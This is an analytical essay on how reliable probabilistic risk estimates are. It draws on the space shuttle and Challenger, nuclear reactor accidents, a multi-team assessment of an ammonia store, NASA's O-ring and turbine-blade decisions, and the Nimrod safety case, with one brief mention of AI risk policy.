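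A second, independent argument for the same conclusion can reduce the doubt. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. That condition is as doubtful here as it was for programs, since experts with the same training may overlook the same thing. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) also want engineers to treat doubt about a safety claim formally, but they expect expert judgment to remain important. A very cautious regulator could assume that harm is certain if the argument fails. A company could then claim a risk of 1 in 100,000 only if it were at least 99.999% sure of its reasoning.

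### Calculated risks and what happened

Engineers usually calculate the risk of a complex machine by probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which they list the sequences of failures that could cause an accident and add up their probabilities. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2015) compared such calculations with experience, focusing on hazards that analysts had missed or underrated.

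Their best-documented case is the space shuttle. NASA's analysts took the most recent shuttle PRA, which included what they had learned from the Challenger accident and from the loss of Columbia in 2003, and used it to work out the risk on earlier flights. They found that the first flight had a risk of about 1 in 12 of killing the crew. NASA's in-house PRAs were much more optimistic, with 1 in 131 in 1995 and 1 in 234 in 1998. Assessments between 2003 and 2010 gave 1 in 61 to 1 in 90. (Estimates from before 1986 ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000.)

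The gap between 1 in 12 and these later figures overstates the error, because the later PRAs described a safer shuttle. The redesign after Challenger had cut the risk by about 40%, and other improvements followed. The early PRAs also left out parts of the vehicle. But Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, compare the predictions with the retrospective risk at the time and still find them many times too optimistic. They think this is largely because the PRAs left out human causes. In their experience, most rocket failures begin with problems such as inadequate testing or an unchecked mistake, whereas PRAs concentrate on faulty parts.

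Benjamin and colleagues tried to make a fairer comparison by estimating what a detailed PRA would have shown just before the Challenger flight. They conclude that the actual risk was about 5 times higher than such a PRA would have shown. By the 87th flight the factor had fallen to about 3. Nobody had carried out such a PRA in 1986, so one of the three researchers reconstructed one from the later model by lowering the probabilities of the two kinds of accident that had destroyed Challenger and Columbia. The lower values came from recent assessments, made after engineers had worked on both problems. An engineer in 1986 might have given higher values, in which case the factor of 5 is too large.

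The "actual" risk comes from a model too. At 1 in 12, NASA would have expected about two losses in the first 25 flights, and there was one. But a risk of 1 in 60 would also have given about a one in three chance of at least one loss, so we can't tell from the flight record which figure is right. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues calculated a risk of 1 in 85 and said that it agreed closely with the two losses in 129 flights. That agreement is weak evidence for the figure, because two losses in 129 flights are compatible with any constant risk between about 1 in 500 and 1 in 18, and the earlier flights had used a more dangerous shuttle than the one in the 2009 model.

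Risk does not fall steadily as a machine is used more. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found little improvement over the first 25 flights and large improvements only after events such as the two accidents. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam, more debris struck the shuttle, and its risk, as estimated in retrospect, rose by about 80%.

Rocket launches provide more data on failures, but less on how well those failures were predicted. Benjamin and colleagues counted launches of 19 rocket families between 1957 and 1999. Among families with at least five launches, 21 of the first 75 launches failed, or 28%. The failure rate over all launches was about 7%. The comparison shows that new rockets fail more often than mature ones, but not whether anyone expected otherwise, because most of these programmes never had a PRA. It also exaggerates how much a typical rocket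 improved, because Russia's Soyuz and Molniya family accounts for over 40% of the launches and operators are more likely to keep flying a rocket that works.

There are estimates, for three of the older rocket families, of how much of the early risk came from missed or underrated hazards. Total early risk was about 10 times the known part for Soyuz and Molniya, which Soviet engineers developed in a great hurry, and about 3 times for the American Atlas. For the American Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket, the two were almost equal. The pattern is plausible, but three rocket families are too few to establish it, and different ways of calculating the early failure rate give quite different answers.

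Nuclear reactors offer the closest thing to a direct test of a very small predicted probability. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, the first modern probabilistic risk assessment, estimated that an American power reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt each year. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors worldwide had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The observed rate was therefore about 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, 4 times the prediction.

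Three accidents are not many, and even if the prediction had been right for every reactor, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more. Benjamin and colleagues treated Fukushima as one event, and counting its three melts separately would raise the factor to between 6 and 7. They suggest that the factor was about 10 in the early years, since two of the accidents came in the first 4,000 reactor-years, but a period that ends soon after an accident will tend to have a high rate. The prediction was also made for American reactors, and only one of the three accidents, Three Mile Island, happened at one.

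Their explanation of the accidents is more useful than the factor of 4. They classify only Fukushima as a known kind of risk. The study had not considered the inadequate control-room instruments at Three Mile Island, and risk analysts did not then model the kind of errors operators made at Chernobyl. Known risks had therefore caused one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the prediction. On this reading, the analysts were roughly right about the hazards they included, and most of the error came from hazards they had left out.

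A factor of 4 or 5 may therefore be much too small for lower probabilities. As engineers reduce the calculated risk, an omitted hazard, such as a flood that disables every pump, can come to account for most of the total risk. Benjamin and colleagues argue that reducing known risks usually reduces missed ones too, because a good fix often protects against more than the hazard it targets. After the Columbia accident, for example, astronauts began inspecting the shuttle in orbit for foam damage, and the inspections also revealed damage from tiny meteoroids. Benjamin and colleagues say that narrow fixes don't have this benefit. None of their evidence concerns systems with a claimed risk near one in a billion.

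### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Researchers can test an estimate without waiting for an accident by asking several teams to assess the same risk. Seven European teams assessed a real ammonia store between 1998 and 2001 in the ASSURANCE project. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. The teams, which included government bodies, research institutes and consultants, received the same documents and visited the site together. Six of them estimated how often each kind of accident would happen.

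Their first estimates differed by up to four orders of magnitude. For the rupture of one 10-inch pipe, they ranged from 2 in 100 million a year to 4 in 10,000. Much of this came from different readings of the question. One team assumed 10 metres of pipe and another 900, and one assumed that the pipe was in use for only 20 hours a year. The teams then repeated the exercise with common assumptions about such things, and the gap for that pipe shrank from 20,000-fold to 6-fold. Other gaps remained large:

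| Accident | Lowest estimate (per year) | Highest estimate (per year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major leak from the 8-inch feed pipe | 1.8 in 10 million | 4.6 in a million | 26 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 4 in 10 million | 1.3 in 100,000 | 33 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads ships | 1.3 in 100,000 | 8 in 1,000 | 615 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 1.5 in a billion | 4.7 in a million | 3,100 |
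| Failure of the arm that unloads trucks | 1.5 in 10 million | 2.1 in 1,000 | 14,000 |

Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining gaps as basically one to two orders of magnitude, except for the arm that unloads trucks, but their own figures show larger gaps for the truck's tank and the ship's arm. For the truck-unloading arm, one team included events such as a truck moving at the wrong moment. It found no data on these events and had to guess, and its guesses dominated the result.

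The teams also disagreed about consequences. Their estimates of the distance at which ammonia gas from a ruptured ship's tank would kill about 1% of people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Nobody knew well how much of the ammonia would dissolve in the water rather than evaporate. For the main refrigerated tank, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the tank vanished and released everything at once, while others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid.

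When the teams combined frequency and consequences, their estimates of how many people would be affected by an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year ranged from 20 to 2,000. Without the most pessimistic team, the range was 20 to 200. The project had invented a dense population around the plant to bring out such differences, so these are not forecasts for a real town. All the teams agreed that the imaginary site would break the Dutch limit of 10 people at that frequency. If the limit had been 100, whether the site met it could have depended on which team did the analysis.

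The exercise gives a rough idea of the size of a typical error. After the teams had agreed on common assumptions, their estimates typically differed from the group's average by a factor of about 3 for pipes and more than 10 for unloading arms and the truck's tank. Errors that large are enough to make an unusually low estimate seriously misleading, even if it is honest. The actual errors may be larger than these differences, because teams that use the same failure data can all be wrong in the same way. On the other hand, the exercise covered only one plant, and the teams had less access to its staff than a real assessor would. Checking the frequency of a rare rupture takes much longer than checking a gas cloud model, which can be tested against experiments. For *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion*, 21 teams compared their gas cloud models with measurements from field trials between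 2021 and 2024.

### Ranking hazards, publishing ranges and adding margins

Defenders of PRA say that its main use is to show which hazards matter most, and that it can do this even if the total is wrong. Hamlin and colleagues explain that NASA's earlier, qualitative methods identified many dangers but made them hard to rank and impossible to add up. Their 2009 assessment attributed 31% of the shuttle's risk to strikes by meteoroids and orbital debris. Debris during launch had been the largest risk in the 2006 version, but fell to third after engineers reduced the loss of foam and planned for repairs and rescue in orbit. Such a ranking could help a manager decide how to spend a limited budget.

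The ammonia teams' results partly support this defence. In the first round, the six teams that calculated frequencies produced very different figures but largely agreed about which accidents were most and least likely. All six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank last or joint last. But when they repeated the calculations, one team's figure for that accident rose about 600-fold, becoming the fourth highest of the team's eleven figures. The seventh team, which counted safety barriers instead of calculating frequencies, had ranked the same accident among the most likely.

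Omissions can distort an assessment's ranking of hazards as badly as its estimate of total risk. If the reconstruction by Benjamin and colleagues is right, about four-fifths of the risk before the Challenger flight came mainly from hazards that a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) would have greatly underrated. Managers who followed the PRA's ranking would have spent their money on other hazards.

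Analysts can also publish a range, which is more honest than a single figure. Hamlin and colleagues, for example, gave 1 in 59 to 1 in 123 around their estimate of 1 in 85. However, such a range usually reflects uncertainty about the hazards in the model and leaves out any hazards the model omits. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise on system reliability in which each team's own error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams, so a reader who saw only one team's report would have overestimated how much the experts knew.

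A third remedy is a safety margin. In its report for 2014, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned that the actual risk of the agency's new rocket and crew capsule could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, especially on early flights. It asked for a "healthy margin" between the calculated figure and the minimum acceptable level of safety. Benjamin and colleagues note that NASA routinely required reserves for cost, schedule and weight, but that policies on space, reactor and nuclear weapon safety had traditionally required none for calculated accident risks. They suggest how large the margin should be for different kinds of project. Applied to a threshold of 1 in 100, their guidelines would work as follows:

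| Type of system | Allowance for missed and underrated hazards | Calculated risk needed to meet a threshold of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with risk levelling off | None | 1 in 100 |
| New, with little time pressure, familiar technology and safety ahead of cost | Equal to the calculated risk | 1 in 200 |
| New, with significant time pressure and new technology, but safety ahead of cost | Twice the calculated risk | 1 in 300 |
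| New, with significant time pressure, new technology, a hierarchical structure, and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | 4 times the calculated risk | 1 in 500 |
| New, with extreme time pressure, a very hierarchical structure, and cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Up to 9 times the calculated risk | 1 in 1,000 |

These margins are much better than none, but they are rough because they come mostly from a handful of space programmes. They apply only when the company has done a full PRA. Companies could also game them, since a company would get the largest margin only by admitting that it was in a great hurry and put its schedule ahead of safety, so somebody else would have to choose the category. The margins cover only hazards that analysts missed or underrated, so a regulator who suspects that a company has picked the lowest of several estimates would need a further allowance.

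*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues, in discussing AI, that people who have to choose can't wait for good probabilities. It points out that the Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that rough, contested estimates are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options. This is a good reason to use rough numbers, but it supports some uses better than others. An estimated 1 in 10 chance that a launch will kill the crew is enough reason to delay it, even if the true risk might be 1 in 50. An estimate of 1 in a million is a much weaker reason to go ahead, because a 1 in 1,000 chance that the engineers have overlooked something serious could make the true risk hundreds of times higher.

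## The Challenger disaster and NASA's 1 in 100,000

Before 1986, managers at NASA, the American space agency, put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. The shuttle Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th flight. The case is relevant to gaming, false precision and complacency because investigators examined both where the figure came from and how engineers' warnings had lost influence.

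Two large solid-fuel rockets, called boosters, helped lift the shuttle off the ground. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, shipped each booster in segments, and at each joint between segments two rubber rings, called O-rings, had to stop hot gas from escaping. On 28 January 1986 a joint in Challenger's right-hand booster leaked, the main fuel tank ruptured 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people on board died. Thiokol's engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could harden the O-rings and cause a disaster, according to "The Challenger Accident", a chapter in *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall center. Company executives and managers at Marshall, which oversaw the boosters, rejected the engineers' calls for a delay.

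### Two figures a thousand times apart

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, and his *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* became Appendix F of its report. He wrote that estimates of the chance of losing the shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high figures and managers gave the very low ones. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

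The accident is strong evidence against the managers' estimate, because at 1 in 100,000 the chance of losing a shuttle in the first 25 flights would have been only 1 in 4,000. NASA also had good evidence against it before the accident. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had studied all previous solid-rocket flights and found that 121 out of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Some of these were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket. With special care over parts and inspection, the figure might drop below 1 in 100, but he doubted anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. Since a shuttle had two boosters, even 1 in 100 per rocket meant about 1 in 50 per flight. NASA's 24 safe flights were consistent with that rate.

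NASA officials replied that Ullian had counted unmanned rockets. For a manned vehicle, they wrote in 1985, the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. The officials added that manned programmes relied on engineering judgment where unmanned ones used numerical probabilities. Feynman found this inconsistent, because they cited NASA's history of success while refusing to count past failures. He also asked why the engineers' judgment differed so much from the managers' if engineering judgment was the better guide.

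Feynman found a similar gap for the shuttle's three main engines, which burned liquid fuel and worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while those at Marshall estimated 1 in 300. NASA's management, to whom the Marshall engineers reported, claimed 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

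Feynman made his own rough estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only 3 of those failures came in the second half. He guessed there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds on a mission, so this came to 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known problems that engineers had not yet solved.

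For the engines, the divide between engineers and managers is less clear than Feynman's opening suggests, because the engineers also disagreed with each other. Rocketdyne's engineers and Marshall's differed by a factor of 33, and the consultant's figure was at least 100 times Rocketdyne's. The managers' figure was lower than all of these. They also gave the same figure, 1 in 100,000, for the boosters, the engines and the whole shuttle, which is suspicious because a shuttle must be riskier than any one of its parts. It seems that nobody had calculated the shuttle's risk from the risks of its parts.

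Feynman interviewed the engineers after the accident, when hindsight may have made them more pessimistic. Estimates from before the accident are better evidence of what NASA could have known.

### What analysts had already told NASA

Several of those estimates exist because NASA planned to launch two space probes, Galileo and Ulysses, from the shuttle. Each would carry 48 pounds of plutonium in its power generators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Launch of Deep-Space Payloads in Limbo*. A shuttle explosion might release some of it, so officials needed to know how likely an explosion was. NASA had a reason to prefer a low estimate of the chance of booster failure, because it would make the missions look safer.

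The consulting firm J. H. Wiggins completed the first study in 1982. Jones recounts in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the analysts identified the boosters as the greatest risk and found a historical failure rate of about 1 in 40. NASA set this rate aside and assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, as an "engineering judgment".

The Air Force then paid for a review by the risk analyst Robert Weatherwax, which appeared in 1983. According to the review, as quoted by Jones, the earlier study gathered failure data and then disregarded it in favour of arbitrary figures, "apparently per sponsor direction". This is the most direct evidence of gaming in the affair. Somebody replaced a figure based on data with one at least 25 times lower, with no change to the rocket. But the reviewers wrote "apparently", and NASA did have an argument for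 departing from the historical rate, since its boosters were newer and engineers had built them to carry people. However, it had no calculation of how much difference this made.

Bedford and Cooke (2001), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, give the Air Force's own estimate as 1 in 35 per launch, while Jones gives it as about 1 in 100. NASA's management rejected the estimate. In 1985 the agency's Johnson Space Center put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 in its analysis for the plutonium missions.

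Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain how such a figure could get into a formal assessment. NASA required the analysts it hired to treat its own experts' opinions as data, alongside the limited flight record. The experts put the chance of booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without any formal analysis. In early studies, analysts used such inputs to calculate that the risk of losing a shuttle was one in several thousand. A reader who saw only that result could not have known that it depended on a guess.

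One outside body, the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel, challenged the guess. Its members came from NASA, the Energy Department and the Pentagon, and it assessed nuclear risks for the White House, which used its figures to decide whether launches should go ahead. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* reports what the panel's chairmen told Congress soon after the accident. Three professional risk analysts had examined 1,903 solid-rocket launches, and the panel concluded that the chance of a booster failure was 1 in 1,000. The panel raised the disagreement with NASA several times but "couldn't stretch the historical data" to reach 1 in 100,000, and the two were still arguing when Challenger exploded.

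| Who gave the figure | Basis | Chance of a booster failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wiggins's analysts, 1982 | Launch records | About 1 in 40 |
| NASA's assumption for the same study | Engineering judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Air Force review, 1983 | Launch records | 1 in 35 (Bedford and Cooke) or about 1 in 100 (Jones) |
| NASA's Johnson Space Center, 1985 | Engineering judgment | 1 in 100,000 |
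| Nuclear safety panel, by early 1986 | 1,903 launches | 1 in 1,000 |
| Range safety officer | Nearly 2,900 launches | 1 in 25 |

Some of these figures are per rocket and others per launch, but that accounts for a factor of two at most. Estimates based on launch records ranged from 1 in 25 to 1 in 1,000, while those based on judgment ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Even the nuclear panel's estimate was generous to NASA, because Feynman thought 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. Some of the panel's members came from NASA, and talk of "stretching" the data suggests that the panel had tried to compromise with the agency.

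At the same hearing Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, called 1 in 100,000 a "design objective" and said that engineers had built the boosters to that level. NASA seems to have used this target as its estimate without calculating the risk at all, rather than calculating it and adjusting the result to fit. An auditor could not have found an error in the calculation because there was no calculation, but anyone who asked to see it would have discovered this at once.

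### Why NASA had stopped calculating

NASA had tried probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) during the Apollo moon programme. General Electric carried out a full assessment and put the chance of landing a man on the moon at less than 5%. NASA's administrator felt that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the effort. Bedford and Cooke take this story from an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, and conclude that NASA gave up on such estimates because publishing them would have threatened the whole space programme.

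Paté-Cornell and Dillon put more weight on a technical failing. The Apollo analysts had allowed for uncertainty by choosing a pessimistic failure rate for each subsystem. Doubling the failure rate of every part out of caution roughly doubles the calculated risk for the whole craft, which misleads anyone who reads it as a best estimate. The astronauts then went to the moon and came back, which discredited the method. Silveira similarly told Congress that the Apollo results were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study".

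The two explanations are compatible, since an agency that fears a number will welcome a technical reason to distrust it. In their magazine article *The Space Shuttle*, Bell and Esch (1989) also point to political factors and a corporate culture rooted in traditional engineering. Engineers in that tradition preferred safety factors, such as building a part to bear twice the expected load. Paté-Cornell and Dillon note that a safety factor of two may mean quite different chances of failure in different systems, so it can't show where to spend money.

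Apollo's success doesn't prove that General Electric's estimate of a less than 5% chance of success was absurd when the company made it. Jones argues that awareness of the danger, especially after a launch-pad fire killed three astronauts in 1967, drove the intense effort that made the missions safe. A frightening estimate can be right about a design and still not match the outcome, because people act on it to reduce the risk. But General Electric's estimate was so far from the eventual record that pessimistic inputs probably explain part of the gap.

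In 1969 a planning group suggested that each shuttle mission should have at least a 95% chance of completion and no more than a 1% chance of death or injury. NASA did not adopt these goals. Bedford and Cooke quote the reason given at the time, which was that managers treat risk numbers "as absolute judgments, regardless of warnings against doing so".

That is almost word for word the charge of false precision, and NASA used it as a reason to do without numbers. But Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that within a few years people at NASA were casually quoting failure probabilities of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million per flight, without much justification, to express confidence. Because NASA had refused to calculate the risk, it had no figures that might have contradicted them.

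The rejected goal would not have made the shuttle very safe. At exactly 1% per mission, a programme of 100 flights has a 63% chance of at least one fatal accident or injury. But the goal would have required someone to explain how the shuttle would meet it when its predecessors had failed 1 time in 25.

### "A safety factor of three"

The decisions that led most directly to the accident concerned a different number, the amount of O-ring damage that engineers would tolerate. The designers had intended there to be no damage. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had scorched an O-ring, which they attributed to a hole in the protective putty. More damage followed, including erosion in three joints on a February 1984 flight.

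According to Power to Explore, the managers' review board at Marshall approved the next flight on the basis of two figures. Analysts calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a quarter-inch-thick O-ring, and laboratory tests showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. The margin between the two figures was about 5%. By approving the launch, the board in effect replaced a standard of no erosion with one of acceptable erosion.

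Feynman examined the formula that NASA used to predict O-ring erosion. Analysts had fitted a curve to data from a similar material, and some measurements were as much as double or half the curve's value. If the 0.090 inches came from that formula, a 5% margin was far too small. The formula also assumed that the O-ring was sealing, but Feynman observed that gas could blow past a ring that had hardly eroded.

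Before Challenger's last flight, officials considered a case in which gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius. In an experiment, the ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman explained the mistake by imagining a bridge whose beams are designed to bear three times the expected load, in case the load is heavier or the steel weaker than anyone thinks. If an ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor at all, because the engineer has misunderstood something and nobody can predict how deep the next crack will be.

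This fits the definition of gaming because officials met a requirement by changing what counted as meeting it. It is also false precision, because they compared thousandths of an inch although they did not understand what caused the damage. None of this involved a probability. An organisation that refuses to state risks as probabilities will still have limits on wear, temperature or running time, and people can game those in the same way.

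### A new rule for cracked blades

Hindsight about the O-rings can't explain what Feynman found in the main engines, because the engines did not cause the accident. NASA had started with a Federal Aviation Administration rule for certifying an engine for a given running time. The rule required two sample engines to each run for twice that time without failing. Feynman added that if other samples failed sooner, the cautious approach was to allow only half the running time of the shortest-lived one.

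Because NASA replaced parts so often, it applied the rule to components, such as the engine's fuel turbopump, instead of whole engines. Inspectors found cracks in some of the pump's turbine blades, the earliest in a set that had run for 1,375 seconds, adjusted for engine power. NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds instead of half that time, about 690 seconds.

Officials defended the 1,375-second limit as conservative. They said one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and 1,375 was less than half of that. Feynman replied that they had picked the best sample. Two others that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. The cracks found at 1,375 seconds could also have started earlier, because the previous inspection had been at 1,100 seconds and recent experiments had produced cracks at 1,150. About two-thirds of the blade sets tested beyond 1,375 seconds had cracked.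 Keeping the limit high was convenient because one of Challenger's engines would be very close to it by the end of the flight.

NASA's officials also proposed to count only a complete fracture as a failure, although the aviation regulator counted a crack as one. By the officials' definition, no engine had ever failed. They reasoned that cracks grow slowly, so inspectors could find and replace a cracked blade before it broke. Feynman conceded that "this may in fact be true". Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades and none had broken, and engineers may already have fixed the problem by reshaping and insulating the blades.

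Standards did slip, but the resulting danger may have been small. The blades are therefore better evidence than the O-rings of how people behave under a schedule, though they reveal less about how much harm results. Each argument sounded reasonable on its own, and an inspector who saw only the latest rule would have had little to object to. The drift is obvious only to someone who compares the current rule with the original.

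### Exaggeration or normalization of deviance

Feynman thought that NASA's management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", but he did not claim to know why. Laboratorium's *Earthbound* (2003) quotes the conclusion of his appendix, where he suggests that managers may have wanted to convince the government that NASA was perfect, to keep its funding. He also allowed that they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean they had communicated very little with their own engineers.

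The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her study of the accident expecting to find misconduct. In Jones's summary, her theory was that competitive pressure leads organisations to break rules, and Challenger looked like a good example. But she found that the actions the commission had treated as violations followed NASA's rules. For instance, managers waived requirements only after a formal risk assessment. She concluded that the accident came from a mistake caused by conformity.

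Her explanation is the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. She named three conditions that allowed it. Engineers and managers had come to share a belief that O-ring damage was an acceptable risk. They worked in a culture that put production and schedules first. And the organisation's structure kept people higher up from seeing how serious the problem was, an effect she called structural secrecy.

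The Marshall history describes how a concern about cold was lost before it reached headquarters. Inspectors first found damage to a secondary O-ring in one of these joints after the January 1985 launch, the coldest up to then, when the O-rings were at 53°F. Thiokol's engineers told a review the next month that cold hardened the rubber and made erosion more likely, though they still judged the joints fit to fly. The presentation at the next level up barely mentioned temperature. The Marshall center's board heard one sentence about the damage, and the final presentation to headquarters left temperature out and described an "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy". NASA's official list of critical parts had classified the joint as having no redundancy since 1982. Most engineers nevertheless believed that the second ring would nearly always work, so the managers who claimed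 redundancy were probably not lying.

They also missed evidence that would have helped them. To check that the O-rings sealed, technicians blew compressed gas between them, and over time they raised the pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The gas made holes in the putty, which let jets of flame reach the rings. The joint near the nozzle had damage on 12% of flights at the lowest test pressure and 88% at the highest, but nobody compared the rates. If they had understood the danger and wanted to hide it, they would have had no reason to make it worse with their own safety test.

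But Vaughan's account is harder to apply to the 1 in 100,000 figure, which didn't come from years of minor damage. NASA was already discounting the historical failure rate in the 1982 study, when the shuttle had flown only a few times, and it had discarded the Apollo estimates long before. Feynman's suspicion about funding looks stronger here, since NASA's leaders had a programme to protect and one of them had openly worried about the effect of the Apollo numbers. Jones adds that the shuttle was unpopular in Congress and that NASA also inflated its promised savings and launch rates.

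The two explanations probably apply to different people and different numbers. Agency leaders tolerated a figure that suited them and did not ask where it came from, while engineers and project managers persuaded themselves to accept damaged O-rings. Feynman himself described much of the second process ten years before Vaughan published her book. He wrote that officials "fooled themselves", and compared their reliance on past flights to taking comfort from the first empty chamber in Russian roulette.

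The difference affects which safeguards work. An independent analyst with access to the data can expose managers who skew an estimate, as the Air Force's reviewers did. But an auditor who looks for dishonesty or broken rules will miss the problem when honest people have followed the procedure and slowly changed what they consider normal.

### Would NASA have been safer without the number?

Opponents of stated risk numbers can make a fair case from Challenger. For years, NASA officials used an unsupported figure to resist a panel with much better evidence. If they had been unable to answer 1 in 1,000 with 1 in 100,000, they would have had to argue about the rocket. Instead, the precise-looking figure helped them turn a warning into a technical dispute, which they described at the congressional hearing as a matter of mathematical judgment rather than actual safety.

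However, NASA mostly managed the shuttle without risk numbers, and that system failed too. Its engineers listed every part whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and each one needed a waiver with a written reason for keeping it. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) was otherwise fairly complimentary, but it concluded that people used these reasons to justify accepting a design "as is", and it found little emphasis on creative ways to remove the danger. The waivers came close to being compliance for show. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that the list held 2,369 critical items before the accident and 4,686 after NASA reviewed it. With thousands of items in the same few categories, a manager could not tell from the list which ones to worry about.

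Crude counts of failures were a much better guide than experienced judgment to where the main danger lay. Wiggins's team had identified the boosters as the greatest risk by 1982, and witnesses told Congress that the nuclear panel considered a booster failure the most likely cause of a catastrophe. But Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, later recalled that people in the programme had thought of the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had".

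The evidence doesn't support Jones's stronger claim that the decision to abandon risk analysis during Apollo was the fundamental cause of the disaster. Counting old rocket failures would have directed attention to the boosters but not to cold O-rings. According to Benjamin and colleagues' reconstruction, even a detailed PRA would have missed most of the risk. Engineers at Marshall had identified the weak joint without using any probabilities. Two of them called the design "completely unacceptable" in January 1979, but their managers preferred Thiokol's assurances.

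The Challenger case gives the least support to the charge that stated risk numbers cause complacency. People at NASA did become complacent, but in the reviews of 1984 and 1985 they drew their confidence from earlier flights, ground tests and the supposed safety margin on O-ring erosion. NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" after only four flights. Managers could have taken the same comfort from these successes without any risk figure. A credible estimate of 1 in 100 might have unsettled them, because at that risk they should have expected a long run of safe flights before a loss.

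Challenger shows that a number can do harm when nobody has to produce the calculation behind it. This is a stronger reason to demand the calculation than to avoid numbers, because without numbers NASA would have relied on the same judgment that produced the 1 in 100,000 figure.

NASA's later experience suggests that its leaders had overestimated how much candour about risk would harm the shuttle programme. Before Galileo could fly, the agency had to pay for an independent assessment, which gave a median estimate of 1 in 78 for the loss of the shuttle. The analysts also concluded that the risk to the public from the plutonium was low, because most shuttle accidents would not release much of it. NASA launched Galileo in 1989. An alarming figure was less shocking after Challenger than it would have been in 1985, but the programme survived the publication of a risk estimate more than a thousand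 times higher than the one its managers had defended.

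## Safety cases and certification figures in other industries

Nobody at NASA had to show a calculation behind the figure of 1 in 100,000. The rules did require an analysis for a British military aircraft that caught fire in 2006 and for the Boeing 787 batteries that failed in 2013. Companies produced both analyses, and both were wrong about the critical hazard.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and reached a hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, later said in a speech that the crew couldn't reach the fire and that no automatic extinguisher covered that part of the aircraft (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

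His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is mostly about the Nimrod's safety case, a document meant to find and deal with catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. British regulations required one for every military aircraft from September 2002. BAE Systems, an aerospace company, wrote the first two phases, a team at the Ministry of Defence completed the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

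The executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what went wrong at each stage. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73, a fire started by the hot duct, had both labels. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team then rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

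According to Army Technology, the team's former leader told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. The word therefore had the same effect as a low number would have had.

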